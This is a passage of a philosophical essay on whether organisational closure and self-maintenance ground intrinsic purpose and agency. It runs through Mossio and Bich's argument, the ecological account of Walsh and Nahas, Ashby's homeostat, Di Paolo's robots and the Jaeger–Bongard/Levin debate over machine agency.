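Read literally, the two conditions also hold for a pair of cells in separate dishes, because each constraint in the pair still depends on another and has another that depends on it. The obvious fix is to require a chain of dependence from each constraint to every other. This matters because Montévil and Mossio offer closure as a way to mark the boundaries between living systems. Simondon had complained that cyberneticians start with a finished individual. With the fix, what counts as one individual is determined by which parts maintain which others, so an observer does not have to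 decide.

### From closure to purpose

Mossio and Bich's argument that such a system has a purpose goes roughly as follows:

1. A closed system's activity helps to maintain the conditions under which the system can exist.
2. So the system exists partly because of the effects of its own activity.
3. When an effect explains in this way why the thing that produces it exists, that effect is the thing's end.
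4. So the end of the system's activity is the system's own existence.

The third premise resembles Wright's formula, but the relevant effects occur in the present organism rather than in its ancestors. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping keeps alive the body that maintains the heart. A knife is different because cutting does not maintain it. Mossio and Bich object that cyberneticians cannot draw this distinction. The cybernetic definition of a goal is the range within which a mechanism holds some variable, whether a designer chose that range or the system would die outside it.

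On this account, even the flower that came together by chance has ends as soon as it begins to maintain itself. Davidson's accidental double also has staying alive as an end, but we can't tell from this account whether he is looking for a pin.

A critic can accept the first two premises and reject the third. An animal is alive today partly because it breathed yesterday, and we can say so without calling survival a goal. Nahas argues similarly, in defence of a rival view, that survival matters only as a cause in Mossio and Bich's explanation and that calling it a goal adds nothing.

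Their account of norms raises the same doubt. Mossio and Bich say an organism must behave in certain ways because it would otherwise cease to exist. A snowman would also cease to exist if it became warm, but nobody thinks it ought to stay cold. They can reply that the snowman does nothing to keep itself cold. That is a real difference, but it means the "ought" must come from the organism's activity, not from the threat of ceasing to exist.

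*With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that supporters often cite Kant as a forerunner. But Mossio and Bich go further than Kant did by asserting that organisms really have purposes.

### A flame, a mule and a rescuer

A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises its own fuel, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. Perry excluded the flame because it did nothing to oppose a gust of wind, but these processes do help it stay alight.

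Mossio and Bich deny that the flame has closure, because it has no set of parts with different jobs that maintain one another. At most, it has one constraint, its overall pattern, which helps to maintain itself. Researchers disagree even about that, since outside conditions may fully determine what the flame does. If the flame does constrain itself, Mossio and Bich accept that it has a minimal intrinsic purpose. This concession is consistent, but it means that closure is not necessary for intrinsic purpose, and anyone who finds a purposeful flame absurd will conclude that self-maintenance is not sufficient for it either.

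A sterile mule is a better case for the closure account. According to Mossio and Bich, evolutionary accounts concern a lineage, which persists because of what its members' traits do. A mule leaves no descendants, but it finds food and heals its wounds as well as a horse does, and closure explains why these activities have a purpose. An evolutionary theorist can reply that the mule's heart is still for pumping, because pumping is the reason hearts spread among horses and donkeys.

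Reproduction is harder for Mossio and Bich to explain. Carrying a foal uses a mare's energy and does nothing to maintain her, so her womb would seem to have no function. In 2011, Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno answered that a parent and its offspring can belong to one longer-lasting organisation that maintains itself. This gives the womb a function, but it brings back something close to the lineage.

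The most difficult case is a woman who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child. She plainly has a purpose, and it is not her own survival. Nahas gives other examples, including people who smoke and salmon that swim upriver to spawn and die. Some apparently useless activities, perhaps including play, may help an animal survive in the long run, but the salmon's last journey does not.

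Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran suggested in 2017 that habits maintain themselves somewhat as organisms do, because performing an action strengthens the bodily arrangements that make it likely to happen again. Nahas objects that, on this view, someone who waves to a waiter has the goal of being able to wave again, when she actually wants his attention. The goal would also belong to the habit rather than to her. And the rescuer may never have done anything of the kind before.

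In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) now considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose because it concentrates on self-production. He instead bases purpose on an organism's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour to maintain itself. This makes the bacterium's swimming more central to the account, but the rescuer's behaviour still does not fit it.

A more modest claim is that self-maintenance determines which things can have purposes, but not which purposes they have. On this view, the rescuer can have purposes because she is alive. We would still need another explanation of why she is trying to save the child, and that explanation might also apply to a machine that isn't alive.

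### Purpose in plain view

The philosopher Denis Walsh begins with behaviour. On his ecological account, as Nahas explains it, an organism has a repertoire of things it can do, and its surroundings offer "affordances", or opportunities for action. A goal is a state that the organism can reliably reach by drawing on its repertoire as those opportunities change. An agent is anything with this ability.

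Walsh's colleague Fermín Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Molecules make honey thicker than water, but we can measure viscosity and relate it to density without mentioning molecules. Similarly, we can see that a squirrel is building a nest without knowing how its cells maintain themselves.

Nahas uses an example from William James to show the difference a goal makes. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press indefinitely against a card placed in between, but Romeo looks for a way over a wall built between him and Juliet. According to Walsh, a goal explains an action because the action was needed to reach it, and a different goal would have called for different actions. The rescuer fits this account, since she tries a window if the front door is blocked.

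The account develops the older idea of plasticity and persistence and shares its problem with the ball in the bowl. Nahas discusses a similar case from biology, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, which moves the ratio back toward equality. The end state explains where the ratio settles from any starting point, but nobody supposes that the species is trying to have equal numbers. Walsh can reply that a species does not choose from a repertoire, but that reply does not exclude a torpedo, which can turn left or right depending on where the ship is.

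Nahas concludes that the organisational account explains how agency arises but allows only one ultimate goal. The ecological account allows the goals we ordinarily recognise, but it assumes agency without explaining it and may not define clearly enough which things have it. Nahas prefers the ecological account and adds that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. A way of life can include the agent's own death, as it does for salmon that die after spawning.

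A torpedo has only one activity, so this addition excludes it. But a machine whose many different activities supported one another over many years might qualify. Nahas could insist that only living things have ways of life, but then he would need something like the organisational account to say what counts as living.

### Machines that keep themselves within bounds

In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that seemed more like an organism than a thermostat is. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the currents sent to the others. Ashby wanted all four magnets to stay near the middle of their range. If one strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The machine could try 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

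A thermostat cannot correct reversed wiring, but when Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat, it could change its settings until it became stable again. He thought animals adapt similarly, by keeping "essential variables", such as body temperature, within the limits needed for survival. But nothing happened to the homeostat itself if a magnet stayed out of range, so its limits were essential only because Ashby had chosen them.

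Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots and discussed the work in a 2003 paper on robots inspired by organisms. Each robot had two light sensors, two wheels and a small network of artificial neurons. A program modelled on natural selection favoured networks that approached lights while keeping each neuron's activity within bounds. If a neuron's activity left those bounds, its connections began to change.

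Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. Holt's swimming creature would have turned away from the light for good. The robots also moved away at first, but the disruption pushed some neurons out of bounds, and their connections changed. In time some of the robots approached lights again, even though none had practised with swapped sensors.

These robots found a new way to reach their target when the old one stopped working, so they did more than follow a fixed rule. But the connection between steady neurons and approaching lights existed only because Di Paolo's selection process had rewarded both. A network might equally well have become steady in the dark. Neither the robots nor the homeostat had closure, because their parts did not produce one another. Mossio and Bich argue more generally that homeostatic models explain how an existing organisation stays stable, but not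 how it produces its own components.

By this standard, a machine would have to make and maintain the parts that make its activity possible. An automated factory that built its own solar panels, tools and control circuits from sand and ore, and replaced each as it wore out, would seem to meet the definition of closure, which does not mention cells or carbon. The factory would have its own continuation as an end, even if people had built it to make cars, because the account concerns its present organisation, not its origin.

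Mossio and Bich know of no clear non-living example of closure outside theoretical models. They expect that anything complex enough to achieve it would be alive or on the edge of life. That may be a sound prediction about chemistry, but if we call the factory living merely because it has closure, the claim that only living things have intrinsic purposes becomes true by definition.

### Jaeger against Bongard and Levin

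In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), the theoretical biologist Johannes Jaeger uses self-production to argue that present AI systems are not agents. He gives three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas people give an algorithm its target. An organism's activity is inseparable from its body, whereas engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Organisms also live in a "large world" where most problems are poorly defined, while algorithms work only on well-defined problems. Jaeger concludes that true agency is "extremely unlikely" to emerge in artificial systems built within the current algorithmic framework.

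The third difference looks weaker now that people routinely give AI systems long and loosely described tasks. The first difference does not depend on how capable the systems are, because even an excellent program does not manufacture the computer it runs on. But Jaeger's inference from self-manufacture to setting one's own goals needs more support. A person can adopt a goal someone else suggested, and bacteria manufacture themselves without obviously choosing goals.

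In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto attributes any apparent agency in machines to the people who made them, a conclusion close to Jaeger's. Soto argues from the precariousness of life, including the need to find food and avoid being eaten, and from organisms' ability to make their own chemical components.

In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the roboticist Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin reject a sharp line between organisms and machines, arguing that the usual contrasts between them describe old machines. Engineers now evolve designs as well as drawing them up, build machines that learn, and make devices out of living tissue. Bongard and Levin had worked with colleagues on "xenobots", clusters of frog cells less than a millimetre across. A computer searched for shapes that would move in a desired way, and the researchers built them from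 cells. The clusters could heal after being cut, and some later versions pushed loose cells into piles that became new moving clusters.

Xenobots are a good counterexample to the view that a designed thing cannot have a purpose of its own. They do less to show that a torpedo can have one, because the researchers built them from cells that already maintained themselves. Mossio and Bich could accept xenobots without changing their account.

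The argument for a continuum also does not show that present AI systems are near the living end of it, since the two ends of a continuum can still be very different. Bongard and Levin may therefore be right that no sharp line exists, while Jaeger is right that today's programs do not produce themselves.

Intermediate cases test both positions. Jaeger's more recent paper *The Cyborg Myth*, which he discusses in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), argues that we could not seamlessly replace ourselves with machine parts over time. Closure suggests one reason. The body of a woman with a pacemaker still maintains nearly all of its other parts, but it does not make or recharge the pacemaker. If surgeons kept replacing her organs with such devices, fewer and fewer of her parts would produce one another. This supports Jaeger's claim that something would be lost, but the loss would be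 gradual, which is more or less what Bongard and Levin would expect.

### Looking for self-maintenance from outside

An observer can learn a good deal about a thing's self-maintenance without looking inside it. She can see whether it grows, whether a cut heals, and whether it falls apart when deprived of food. She can also measure what goes in and what comes out. All of this counts as behaviouristic study in the 1943 sense.

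Repair alone can mislead an observer. Suppose one sealed machine makes its own spare parts, while another contains 50 ready-made spares and an arm that fits them. If one part fails each month, the two will recover equally well for just over four years. The second machine's behaviour will reveal the difference only when it runs out of spares, which may never happen if somebody secretly delivers more.

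She could discover the deliveries by recording what the machines take in. A machine that takes in only sand and ore must make its own circuits, while one that receives finished circuits need not. But she still would not know which parts maintain which others, and that pattern defines closure. Biologists find it in a cell by tracing molecules and disabling particular enzymes, which is functional study.

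She has less to establish under the ecological account, because the goals it describes are meant to be visible in what an organism does. But some of the behaviour that looks most like self-preservation does not involve self-production. A robot that goes to a socket when its battery runs low may protect itself more actively than a lichen on a rock, although only the lichen makes its own parts. If she established that the lichen has closure, she would confirm the first premise of Mossio and Bich's argument, but she could not determine whether to accept the third by observing the lichen further.
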